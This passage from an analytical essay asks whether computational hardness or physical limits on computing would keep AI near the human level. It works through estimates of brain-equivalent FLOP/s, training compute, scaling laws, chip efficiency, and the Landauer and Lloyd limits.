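A more practical argument comes from computational physics, where researchers know the equations but can't solve them. The standard example is the band gap of a material, a range of energies that its electrons cannot have. It determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell absorbs, so engineers want to predict it accurately for materials that nobody has made.

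In principle, Schrödinger's equation gives the answer, but an exact solver has to store a number for each combination of the electrons' positions. With N electrons and a grid of K points in each of three dimensions, that makes K^(3N) numbers. A sodium atom and a chlorine atom, the basic unit of table salt, have 28 electrons in total, so even a crude grid of 10 points per dimension requires 10^84 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

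Physicists therefore approximate. A cheap method called LDA treats the electrons around each point as if they were part of a uniform cloud, and its running time grows roughly as N³. A much better one, GW, grows roughly as N⁴. Suppose a small supercomputer needs a minute for 100 electrons with the cheap method and 100 minutes with the better one:

| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1.7 hours |
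| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

Both methods run in polynomial time, which shows that a polynomial-time method isn't necessarily practical. They are also inaccurate. LDA often gets the gap wrong by a factor of two or more. In one well-known comparison, the full version of GW was still off by 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. No current method can guarantee an error below 1% for an arbitrary material.

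The computing time available to any AI is a tiny fraction of what exact methods would need, so a superhuman AI would have to approximate as well. This is a good reason to doubt stories in which an AI designs a working molecular factory without doing any experiments. The design would require several accurate predictions in a row, each harder than predicting a band gap. A cleverer mind would not necessarily find good enough approximations, because mathematics limits how accurate an answer can be for a given amount of computing, and that limit might be too low.

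It might also be encouraging, as it was with proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Ramez Naam, whose argument against a sudden leap in machine intelligence Gwern quotes, listed some kinds of protein folding as exponentially difficult problems. DeepMind's AlphaFold later learned to predict the shapes without solving the equations of motion. Its developers trained it on about 170,000 structures measured in laboratories. It also compares a protein with its evolutionary relatives, because parts of the chain that tend to mutate together are often in contact. In a blind contest in 2020, its typical error was about one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom.

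These proteins were easier than the worst case because of natural selection. Cells depend on proteins that fold quickly and reliably, and organisms whose proteins got tangled left fewer descendants. So most proteins found in nature have a shape that is feasible to find.

AlphaFold shows that useful prediction doesn't require exact equations. It doesn't show that prediction can replace experiments, since its training data came from decades of laboratory work and biologists still use it alongside experiments. Predicting a protein's shape is also easier than predicting what a newly invented molecule will do inside a cell. Many learning systems that predict band gaps train on the output of the approximate methods and inherit their errors. Training on measured gaps avoids this but requires experiments to measure the gaps.

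Inexact answers are often enough. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 candidate materials with 100 electrons each. Running LDA on all of them takes a week. Running GW on the most promising tenth takes another ten weeks, whereas running it on the whole list would take almost two years. The laboratory then makes and tests a handful. An AI that was better than human experts at choosing which approximation to use, and when to stop calculating and measure something, would outperform them without getting an exact answer.

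### Where would hardness hold a machine back?

Gwern thinks every step of the argument from complexity, up to the one about long-term effects, is doubtful or false. He first points out that hardness results usually concern the worst case. Satisfiability is intractable in general, yet engineers routinely solve instances with millions of variables, for example to check software. No theorem shows that the problems a superhuman AI would meet are as tractable, and cryptographers choose problems whose typical cases are hard. A random password of ten letters and digits, with capitals allowed, has about 8 × 10^17 possibilities, and a superintelligence allowed only one guess would have no better chance of getting it right than anyone else.

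His next point is about approximation. Programs have found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that is within 0.05% of the shortest possible. But for some problems even a rough answer is hard to guarantee. If someone sets the variables of a 3-SAT formula by flipping coins, each condition fails only if all three of its parts are false, so on average seven eighths of the conditions hold. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a noticeably larger fraction, even on formulas where some setting satisfies every condition.

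In the worst case, even the best feasible method can guarantee hardly more than choosing at random would. This is a clear example of a hard limit, but it has little to do with practice, where solvers often satisfy every condition. In some tasks a nearly correct answer is worthless, as with a proof that contains one false step. But proofs are easy to check, so a machine can discard its failed attempts.

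Problems that are computationally hard for machines are hard for people too. Gwern quotes Aaronson's remark that robots wouldn't need to solve arbitrary NP problems to defeat humanity, and that "they’d merely need to be smarter than us". This doesn't rule out that people are already near the limit, in which case machines could surpass them only slightly. The superhuman level at which computers play chess and Go is evidence against that. Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, mentioned it in the same passage where he argued that some mathematical problems will always be too complicated for computers. As Gwern notes, those games are computationally hard in just the way Myhrvold had in mind.

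Chess also shows what is wrong with premise four. With good pruning, a program has to examine roughly six times as many positions for each further move it looks ahead. A million times more computing therefore adds fewer than eight moves, or about four by each player. Still, a player who sees four moves further than an otherwise equal opponent will win most of their games.

Small advantages also add up when a contest has many rounds. Someone who wins 55% of independent rounds will win the majority of 101 rounds about 84% of the time, and the majority of 1,001 rounds more than 99.9%. Small advantages add up this way only in contests. A company that predicts crop yields 1% better than its competitor may take the whole market for forecasts, but its better predictions will not increase the yields.

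Naam used steeply rising difficulty to make a different point, that AI systems designing better AI systems would soon stall. If designing a mind of intelligence I takes I² units of work, he says, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself, because √2 ≈ 1.4 is about 70% of 2.

In this arithmetic, the AI has less time than the team had. A team with an intelligence of 1 needs four units of time to build an AI of intelligence 2. In the same four units, that AI does eight units of work, enough to build a successor of intelligence √8 ≈ 2.8. If every generation starts from scratch with the same time and hardware, intelligence levels off at 4. If each generation builds on the work of the one before, intelligence keeps rising at a steady rate. Naam may well be right that there will be no intelligence explosion, but in both cases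 the machines end up much more intelligent than the team that built the first one.

The hardness of a task could keep machines close to human level only if people already do about as well as any feasible method can. That is true of noughts and crosses, which a careful ten-year-old can play perfectly, and of guessing a random password in one try, where no method beats chance. But such tasks are difficult to find among the things experts spend their careers on.

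People are very poor at exhaustive search. If each of the 30,000 experts in DeepMind's definition of superintelligence checked one possibility every second for ten years, together they would check about 10^13 possibilities, enough to cover 43 yes-or-no choices. Even if each brain could unconsciously check a billion possibilities a second, the total would cover only about 73 choices. Real research problems involve far more choices than that, so experts who solve one must be relying on structure in the problem, approximation, or some other way around the search. A computer that makes 10^18 checks a second would repeat the experts' 10^13 checks in about ten microseconds. If a program can also find the kind of structure that people find, the hardness of the worst cases will not keep it at the experts' level.

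## How much computing superhuman AI might need

If hard problems don't keep machines at the human level, the next step is to estimate how much computing it would take to pass it. Running a mind takes some number of operations per second (FLOP/s), and creating one takes a total number of operations (FLOP), mostly for training. The developer has to create the program only once and can then copy it with almost no computing, but every copy needs hardware to run on.

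### What it takes to run a brain

Nobody has a superhuman AI to measure, so most estimates start from the brain. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do every cognitive task a brain does, given the right software. He worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and consulted more than 30 experts. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and less than 10% likely that more than 10^21 is needed.

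These figures are for an amount of computing that would be enough, and the minimum may be far lower. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when you have only one bridge to study. If that bridge contains 100,000 bricks, 100,000 are enough, but a better design might use far fewer.

He tried four methods and put the most weight on counting the signals that brain cells send each other. A neuron fires by sending an electrical spike to other neurons through its synapses. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and Carlsmith thinks a typical neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. That makes

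10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes a second = 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second.

He allows 1 to 100 FLOP to compute the effect of each signal, which gives a total of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Computing when each of the 10^11 neurons should fire gives the same range, at 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron.

This count is uncertain because it leaves out how synapses change as a person learns, and the slower chemical signals and local electric fields through which cells also influence each other. Carlsmith expects these processes to add little, because most are slower, rarer or less precise than spikes. But simulating a whole brain with one very detailed model of a neuron might take 10^21 FLOP/s. On the other hand, neurons are noisy and often duplicate each other's work, so it may be unnecessary to model every one. Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower figure more convincing.

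His second method starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can roughly do, then scales up the computing required to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that 10^9 calculations a second could replace the retina, the layer of the eye that does the first stage of seeing. The whole brain is 10^3 to 10^6 times larger, depending on whether one compares mass, synapses or energy use, so it would need 10^12 to 10^15 calculations a second. However, the retina does more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating motion. Neural networks that predict its output more accurately also use more computing, and scaling those up gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

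An estimate based on image recognition falls in between. The network EfficientNet-B2 classifies a picture with about 10^9 FLOP, so it uses 10^10 FLOP/s at ten pictures a second, about as fast as people can do it. Carlsmith's middle guess is that fully human performance would take 100 times more, and that the task uses between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of the brain. On these guesses, which he calls "very made-up", matching the whole brain would take 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s.

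The third method estimates an upper limit from the brain's power supply of about 20 watts. Erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, so the brain can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If every operation erased about eight bits, an ideal computer with the same power could do roughly 10^21 FLOP/s. This limit isn't strict, because a computation can in theory erase very few bits.

The last method, which Carlsmith examined only briefly, compares how fast brains and computers move information. The research project AI Impacts estimated that the brain moves information as fast as supercomputers that perform 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. A looser comparison by Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, suggested 10^14 FLOP/s or less.

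The plausible estimates differ by a factor of 10,000 or more, and current hardware covers much of that range. Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* gives the speed of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, as about 10^15 FLOP/s at the precision developers often use for training. By Carlsmith's central estimate, one such chip does enough arithmetic to match one brain.

On that basis, AI could meet DeepMind's definition of superintelligence with as much computing as 300,000 brains. That would run 3,000 expert-level copies at 100 times human speed, enough to match the definition's 30,000 experts.

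| FLOP/s for one brain | H100 chips for one brain | H100 chips for 300,000 brains |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 0.01 | 3,000 |
| 10^15 | 1 | 300,000 |
| 10^17 | 100 | 30 million |
| 10^21 | 1 million | 300 billion |

A typical AI data centre has the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s, according to Construction Physics, and Meta is planning a campus in Louisiana with over four million. Meeting the central estimate would therefore take three typical data centres. The table is optimistic in some ways, because real programs rarely use a chip's full capacity, and speeding up one mind 100 times is harder than running 100 minds side by side, since the parts of a single mind have to wait for each other.

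### One gaming card

Some people think even Carlsmith's central figure is too high. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Steven Byrnes (2023), who works on AI modelled on the brain, gave a 75% chance that a single gaming PC could run an AI as fast as a person and as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann. The PC would have an RTX 4090 graphics card, which does about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s. At the time, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was that human-level AI would need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, thousands of times more.

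Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's count of signals, but thinks 10^14 synapses is a much better estimate than 10^15 and that one operation per signal is enough. These changes lower the total to between 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP/s. He then argues that a programmer who understood how the brain learns would not need to simulate neurons, just as a laptop can multiply two numbers without simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator, which would be far slower.

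Reproducing a machine's behaviour exactly can take far more computing than imitating it loosely. The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who tried to reproduce its behaviour exactly struggled to make his program keep up on a PC a thousand times faster, though looser imitations, good enough to play the games, had run on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. Byrnes thinks understanding the brain's methods could similarly reduce the computing needed by a factor of about 100.

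Chess also shows that brain size is a poor guide to how much computing a program needs. Byrnes, following up a remark by Christiano, estimates that a network with fewer than 50 million adjustable numbers, compared with about a billion synapses in a honey bee, can play better than any person.

Memory is the weaker part of Byrnes's case. He first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of learned information, and the card could read all of it 100 times a second. A reader then reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes raised his limit to 100 gigabytes but kept his conclusion, saying that his other guesses had left enough room. Still, 100 gigabytes is about four times the card's own memory, and the card could read that much only ten times a second.

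The most detailed objection came from Jacob Cannell, who has written at length about brains and chips. Most pairs of neurons in the brain have no connection, but graphics cards reach their top speed only on dense grids of numbers. Cannell estimates that filling in the missing connections with zeros would raise the requirement to about 10^17 FLOP/s. Fetching the data would also take about 100 cards, because the brain model needs 10^14 bytes a second and each card can read only 10^12. According to Byrnes, Cannell thinks training such an AI would take about 1,000 cards.

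This disagreement matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to regulate AI by monitoring large data centres, but it matters less to whether finite computing is enough for superhuman AI, since even 1,000 cards would fill only a small part of such a centre.

### A lifetime of learning, a billion years of evolution

A computer as fast as a brain is no use without the program. One way to estimate the cost of creating it is to count the computing a person does while growing up. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so with Carlsmith's central figure,

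10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP.

A typical AI data centre, with 100,000 chips, could do that in under three hours at full speed. A commenter on Byrnes's later essay *Foom & Doom 1* used a slightly lower figure, 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and estimated that it would cost about $200,000 in 2025.

The obvious objection is that a newborn's brain is not a blank computer. Evolution had already designed it to learn, and that took a great many lives. Ajeya Cotra, also of Open Philanthropy, included this cost in her 2020 report on "biological anchors", which used several estimates of this kind to forecast when AI would transform the world. Her highest estimate adds up the activity of every nervous system since the first neurons. Roughly, 10^21 animals were alive at any time, each with a nervous system doing about 10^4 FLOP/s, for about a billion years, or on the order of 10^16 seconds:

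10^21 × 10^4 × 10^16 = 10^41 FLOP.

A typical AI data centre would need about 30 trillion years for that.

Most of these animals are tiny worms called nematodes. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* calls this damning, because what individual worms computed had no bearing on how humans evolved. That is a good reason not to treat 10^41 as a prediction, but the figure still works as a ceiling, since leaving out the worms only lowers it.

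Two other objections suggest that the evolution-based estimate is too low. The first is that evolution also needed a world for the animals to live in, which a computer repeating the process would have to simulate. In a discussion of *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a commenter guessed that this might take ten billion graphics cards at 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s each, or 5 × 10^24 FLOP/s in total, about half of what the nervous systems themselves would take. The second is that evolution on Earth may have been lucky. Anyone who asks how long evolution took lives on a planet where it produced intelligence, however many other planets failed, so producing intelligence might typically take much more computing than Earth's history suggests.

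Engineers don't have to repeat evolution's search for intelligence. They can study brains, design learning methods and train on text that people have already written. The brain design that evolution found is also compact. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes points out that it has to fit in the genome, which holds less than a gigabyte, and that humans went on to invent farming, computers and rockets without any change to that design.

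He concludes that a fairly simple method of learning is still undiscovered, that language models don't have it, and that with it a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level AI from scratch. He expects this to take a thousandth of the computing that went into language models in 2022. For GPT-4, which OpenAI trained that year, a thousandth would be about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or eight years on one RTX 4090.

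Byrnes answers people who think someone would already have found such a method by noting that nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis either, despite a million-dollar prize. A language model helped to prove the hypothesis in 2026, which makes the comparison awkward. That doesn't refute him, because language models may still lack something that brains have, but nobody has yet shown that the method he expects exists.

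### What the largest training runs have produced

Developers have now used far more than a lifetime's computing to train single models. The research group Epoch AI lists Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, as the model with the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The table compares it with some earlier models.

| | Training compute (FLOP) | Human lifetimes at 10^24 FLOP |
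|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2.3 × 10^21 | 0.002 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 500 |
| Evolution, by Cotra's estimate | 10^41 | 10^17 |

The newest models may have used more. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which would put the largest runs of late 2026 at around 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Part of that growth came from longer runs. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* attributes about a third of the progress since 2018 to them and says growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer.

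All this computing has produced uneven abilities. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that professionals were paid to do, and measures how often the agent's work is at least as good. When Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" that Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, scored 41.3%. It still fell short on most of the projects in the same month that a Claude model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

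With the methods of 2026, then, a lifetime's worth of computing is not enough to match people at everything, and hundreds of lifetimes' worth may not be either. Yet models have surpassed nearly everyone in some fields with a tiny fraction of the computing that evolution used. It is hard to say how much more the remaining fields need, because a model that fails at a freelance project may lack computing, practice at long jobs, or a way to learn from its mistakes as it works. Even a score of 100% on such projects would only show that a model could match individual professionals, which falls well short of DeepMind's definition.

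The brain needs much less computing to learn than an AI model does, but a trained model is easier to put to work. Byrnes notes that raising a child to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes only about 20 times the computing of one further year of her work. The ratio is far higher for AI. The operations used to train Grok 4 could run about 16,000 brains for a year, at Carlsmith's central figure for the brain's computing. A developer with enough computing to train a human-level AI this way can therefore run a great many copies of it.

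Cotra's forecast shows that a brain-based estimate can be misleading even when most of it is sound. She expected transformative AI around the 2050s, which soon looked late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) traces the error mainly to her estimate that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, when the gain was closer to 200%. Her inputs together implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, while the later estimate was 10.7-fold. Over six years, effective compute would grow about 2,200-fold at the first rate and 1.5 million-fold at the second.

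Cotra's starting point was also weak. She guessed that the AI algorithms of 2020 were roughly 300 times less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing kidneys with dialysis machines and leaves with solar panels. In *Open Thread 422*, Astral Codex Ten passes on David Schneider-Joseph's observation that such comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so they could not show how good the algorithms of 2020 were.

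### What ten times more computing buys

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how language models improve with scale. A model's loss is its average penalty for predicting text badly. They found that when developers balance the size of the model and the amount of text sensibly, the loss L falls with training compute C roughly as

L ∝ C^(−0.05).

Ten times more computing cuts the loss by about 11%, since 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89. Halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times more. Later measurements also allow for a minimum loss, because no one can predict text perfectly.

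By this rule, returns diminish steeply. The roughly 10,000-fold increase in computing from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would have cut the loss by only 37%. But loss is a poor guide to what a model can do. GPT-2 could write a passable paragraph before becoming incoherent, while GPT-4 could pass professional exams, though better methods also contributed to the improvement. Genewein and colleagues describe scaling laws as highly predictive over a limited range and note that simple ones sometimes fail. The curve also depends on the kind of AI. Byrnes points out that two network designs already followed different curves in 2020, and he expects the next kind of AI to follow another.

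Suppose the returns are poor, and each step up in ability costs ten times as much as the one before. If today's level costs C₀, a level n steps higher costs

C₀ × 10^n.

Step n takes a finite amount of computing, however large n is. All the earlier steps together add only about 11% to the computing needed for the last one. But no finite amount is enough for every step, because the computing needed eventually exceeds any limit. Improving an AI forever would therefore take unlimited computing, but making one that outperforms 30,000 experts would take a fixed amount, though it might be huge.

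More computing might not be enough if each tenfold increase added only half as much ability as the one before. If the first increase added 1 unit of ability, the gains would be 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and would never total more than 2. If superhuman ability required 3 units, no amount of computing would reach it with that method. In fields where machines already surpass people, any such ceiling must be above the human level, but nobody has measured where it is in other fields. A developer who reached the ceiling of one method could still try another, and the brain shows that human-level ability can be reached with very little computing.

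Better algorithms also reduce the computing needed for each step. If superhuman AI were six tenfold steps beyond Grok 4, it would take 5 × 10^32 FLOP. But if algorithms became three times as efficient each year for ten years, the same result would take about 8 × 10^27 FLOP, only 17 times what Grok 4 used. The six steps are an arbitrary choice, and the efficiency gains could stop before ten years.

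The cost of running a model also falls. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and algorithms cut the cost of a fixed AI workload by a factor of at least four every year. At a fourfold cut per year, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

The computing needed to run a model matters more now that developers also improve a model's abilities by letting it reason longer before it answers. A commenter on *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that this soon becomes more expensive than hiring people. Training is a one-time cost, but the user pays for long reasoning on every problem.

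Estimates of how far algorithms can still improve are guesswork. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) suggests that training efficiency could improve by around 12 orders of magnitude. Five come from comparing the 10^24 FLOP of a human lifetime with the 10^29 FLOP the paper projected for "GPT-6". The other seven, the midpoint of a range from four to ten, come from possible ways to improve on human learning. People spend only a small part of their lives in focused study, their brains have to grow and survive as well as think, and they can share what they know only through language.

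The first part seems too confidently stated. Grok 4 used about 500 times a lifetime's computing, which is less than three orders of magnitude. A model that matched people at everything might need more, but nobody knows how much. The second part is a rough judgement about designs that do not exist. Still, it would be surprising if evolution had produced the most efficient possible way to learn to write software, since it never selected anyone for that skill.

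### Is the brain already near the limit?

Cannell has a more physical reason to expect trouble just past the human level. In *Brain Efficiency*, he argues that the brain already computes with almost as little energy as conventional hardware ever could. In short:

1. The energy each operation takes limits how much computing anyone can afford.
2. The brain is already close to the practical limit on energy efficiency for ordinary computers, which erase information as they work.
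3. A chip that matches the brain's efficiency will therefore have little room left to improve.
4. Going far beyond the brain will then take far more energy, so AI is unlikely to race ahead soon after it reaches the human level.

If the brain were instead a million times less efficient than the limit, hardware could still become a million times more efficient after matching the brain. Cannell thinks that improvement would take perhaps two decades at current rates, or much less if AI sped up the work.

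Two claims about energy use best support his second step. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply to him, quotes his view that a synapse multiplies and adds continuous quantities, which takes orders of magnitude more energy than flipping a switch. He also holds that moving signals the length of the wires uses most of the energy anyway. Better switches alone can't fix either problem.

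The reply disputes this, and physicists whom Carlsmith consulted also doubted that the brain is so efficient. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert points out that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its fibre, and he expects this to be very far from the theoretical limit. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel says that the signal to kick your leg uses far more energy than the information in it requires. But these doubts leave the second step open, because they compare the brain with the theoretical minimum, while Cannell's claim is about what anyone could build in practice. Wolpert also allows that some processes in cells, such as the assembly of proteins, are very efficient.

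The fourth step is easier to judge because it depends on how much energy "far more" is. The 300,000 brains in DeepMind's test would use 6 megawatts at the brain's 20 watts each. Cannell himself expects early human-level AI to run on chips about 100 times less efficient than the brain, which would raise the total to 600 megawatts. Meta plans to have 5,000 megawatts at its Louisiana campus. Byrnes calculates that running a single mind, even on hardware 1,000 times less efficient than a brain, would use about $2 of electricity an hour, less than his local minimum wage.

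A machine also doesn't have to be more energy-efficient than the brain to think better. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* compares birds and planes to argue that something can be as efficient as possible by one measure and very inefficient by another. A brain has to fit through the birth canal and run on food, while a data centre can use a million times more power if its owner will pay for it.

Cannell's argument is therefore mainly a reason to expect slower progress after AI reaches the human level. It also concerns only the energy each operation takes. A program that needs a tenth as many operations saves as much energy as a chip ten times more efficient, and nobody knows how few operations intelligence requires.

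## How much computing Earth and the solar system can supply

At Carlsmith's central figure, the 300,000 brains that would meet DeepMind's definition of superintelligence need 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s. On paper, one data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, can already do more than that. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the site of that name had the computing power of about 1,112,000 H100 chips in August 2026, running on 946 megawatts. At 10^15 FLOP/s per chip,

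1,112,000 × 10^15 ≈ 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP/s,

which is enough for about 1.1 million brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each.

That is the chips' peak speed, and large training runs often achieve only about 20% of it. At that rate, Colossus 2 could run about 220,000 brains, slightly fewer than DeepMind's test requires. Three companies also share the site.

A few other data centres are about as big. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks a campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November, with 1,037 megawatts, though Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates its computing at only 818,000 H100s' worth. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 megawatts. Most of these power estimates are probably accurate to within a factor of 1.4. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the largest site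 it tracks should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

If the central estimate for the brain is roughly right, there is already almost enough hardware for DeepMind's test. If a brain takes 10^21 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thought less than 10% likely, the test needs 3 × 10^26 FLOP/s. With chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2, that would take about 2.6 × 10^14 watts, more than 70 times the world's electricity supply. Supplying that much computing would depend heavily on whether chips can still improve.

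### Are chips about to stop improving?

The computer scientist Tim Dettmers (2025), in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, says the improvement is nearly over. He is known for methods that let AI models run on less memory, and his argument starts from how chips work:

1. Useful computing requires moving data as well as doing arithmetic. Smaller transistors make arithmetic much cheaper, but they help much less with moving data.
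2. Each further step of progress in AI takes exponentially more computing.
3. Until about 2018, AI chips delivered exponentially more computing per dollar, which cancelled out the rising cost. Since then they have improved through one-off changes, such as storing numbers in 16 bits, then 8, then 4, and few such changes remain.
4. Progress will therefore become exponentially more expensive, and will be physically infeasible after another year or two of scaling.

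The first step is sound. A processor keeps data in several layers of memory built with the same technology, and the larger layers are slower mainly because they are farther from the arithmetic units. Dettmers says that memory now takes up almost all of a chip's area, and that a manufacturer could easily add more arithmetic units but couldn't feed them data fast enough.

The evidence on the third step is mixed. Between October 2025 and June 2026, the computing power of Colossus 2 grew fourfold, but so did its estimated cost, from $9.1 billion to $35.8 billion. The price per H100-equivalent stayed at about $32,000, so all of the growth came from higher spending. These figures cover only eight months at one site. Over a longer period, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that performance gains have generally come with higher prices and greater energy use.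 But Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing per dollar still grows by about half each year, which is hard to reconcile with a peak in 2018.

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the AI company Together AI, replied a week later that developers waste most of their hardware's capacity. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case. Training runs use about 20% of the chips' capacity, and running a finished model often uses less than 10%. Developers had also trained the 2025 models on older chips, so those models did not show what the newest chips could do.

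In a debate on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Dettmers blamed the movement of data, while Fu blamed the performance that developers leave unused. They seem to be describing the same problem, because one reason chips sit idle is that they are waiting for data. If Fu is right, developers have some room to improve, but not a lot. Raising utilization from 20% to 100% would be a fivefold gain, about as much as training compute has been growing each year.

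Judging by rising scores on the Remote Labor Index, progress had not visibly slowed by late 2026. Dettmers allowed until 2027 for a slowdown, so he may still be right about costs. But his argument is about how much progress people can afford, and a developer who found better algorithms could keep making progress on the same chips.

Dettmers also compares chips to the human brain, which he thinks has reached a physical limit because a pregnant woman could not digest enough food to support two larger brains. But Colossus 2 can already draw as much power as 47 million brains.

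### The least energy a computation can use

The laws of physics allow far better chips than today's. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit of information must give off at least a certain amount of heat. For example, a box containing a single gas molecule can store a bit, which is 0 if the molecule is in the left half and 1 if it is in the right half. Erasing the bit means making sure the molecule ends up on the left, wherever it was before.

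One way to do this is to push a piston slowly in from the right until the gas has half its original volume. The molecule keeps hitting the piston, so pushing takes work. For one molecule at temperature T, the pressure at volume v is kT/v, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Adding up the work from the full volume V down to V/2 gives

∫ (kT/v) dv = kT ln 2.

The molecule ends up with the same average energy it started with, so all this work leaves the box as heat. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the Landauer limit is

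1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

One joule can therefore erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits. This limit applies to every kind of memory, because a bit that could be 0 or 1 has more entropy than one that is certainly 0, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to gain at least as much entropy as the bit loses. In 2012 Antoine Bérut and colleagues tested the limit with a tiny glass bead that a laser could hold in either of two positions. The more slowly they erased the bit, the closer the heat released came to Landauer's figure.

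Erasing a bit takes less energy, at minimum, in a colder computer, but cooling a computer on Earth doesn't save energy overall. At 3 kelvin, the minimum is a hundredth of what it is at room temperature, and a refrigerator uses at least the other 99% to move the heat back up to room temperature.

To convert bits to operations, Forethought assumes 8-bit numbers. An operation turns two of these into one, so it loses at least 8 bits. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for some intermediate steps, which gives a limit of about 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. It puts current chips at about 10^13 FLOP per joule, around three million times less. Colossus 2 performs only about 2.3 × 10^12 8-bit operations per joule at full speed.

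Ordinary chip designs are unlikely to reach the Landauer limit. Forethought reports an Epoch AI estimate that the current kind of chip could become about 200 times more efficient. One difficulty is that thermal noise can flip a bit. If the chance of a flip falls as e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy of the signal, an error rate of one in 10^25 requires a signal of about 58 kT. A chip that dissipates this energy after each operation uses more than 80 times the Landauer limit, not counting the energy used to move data.

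### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to steps that lose information. The AND operation, for example, returns 1 if both its inputs are 1 and otherwise returns 0. Someone who sees a 0 cannot tell whether the inputs were 00, 01 or 10.

A reversible operation keeps enough information to recover its inputs. The Toffoli operation, for example, takes in three bits and outputs three. The first two never change, and the third flips only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and repeating the operation returns it to 0. Engineers can build any program out of such operations.

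The program also has to get rid of its intermediate results without erasing them. In 1973, Charles Bennett showed how a computer can do this. It runs the program, copies the answer, and then runs every step backwards until its working memory is blank again, so only the copy of the answer will ever need erasing.

Reversible computing takes about twice as many steps as ordinary computing and a lot more memory. It also has to be slow, because in most designs the heat from each operation falls only in proportion to the speed. A machine that runs ten times slower gives off a tenth of the heat per operation, but it takes ten of them to do the same work in the same time. Reversible computing therefore saves energy by using more hardware, which makes it most attractive where energy is scarcer than material.

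### One kilogram at the limit of physics

Physics also limits the speed of computers that erase nothing. Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, worked out the limit for a one-kilogram computer with a volume of one litre. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs a time of at least πħ/2E to change into a clearly different state, so it can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second. A kilogram of matter has an energy of mc² ≈ 9 × 10^16 joules, which gives

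2 × 9 × 10^16 / (3.14 × 1.05 × 10^-34) ≈ 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second.

Dividing the energy among more parts doesn't change the total number of operations per second, because each part slows in proportion. Lloyd's computer could store about 10^31 bits. If each brain needs 10^15 operations a second, the computer would be fast enough for more than 10^35 brains.

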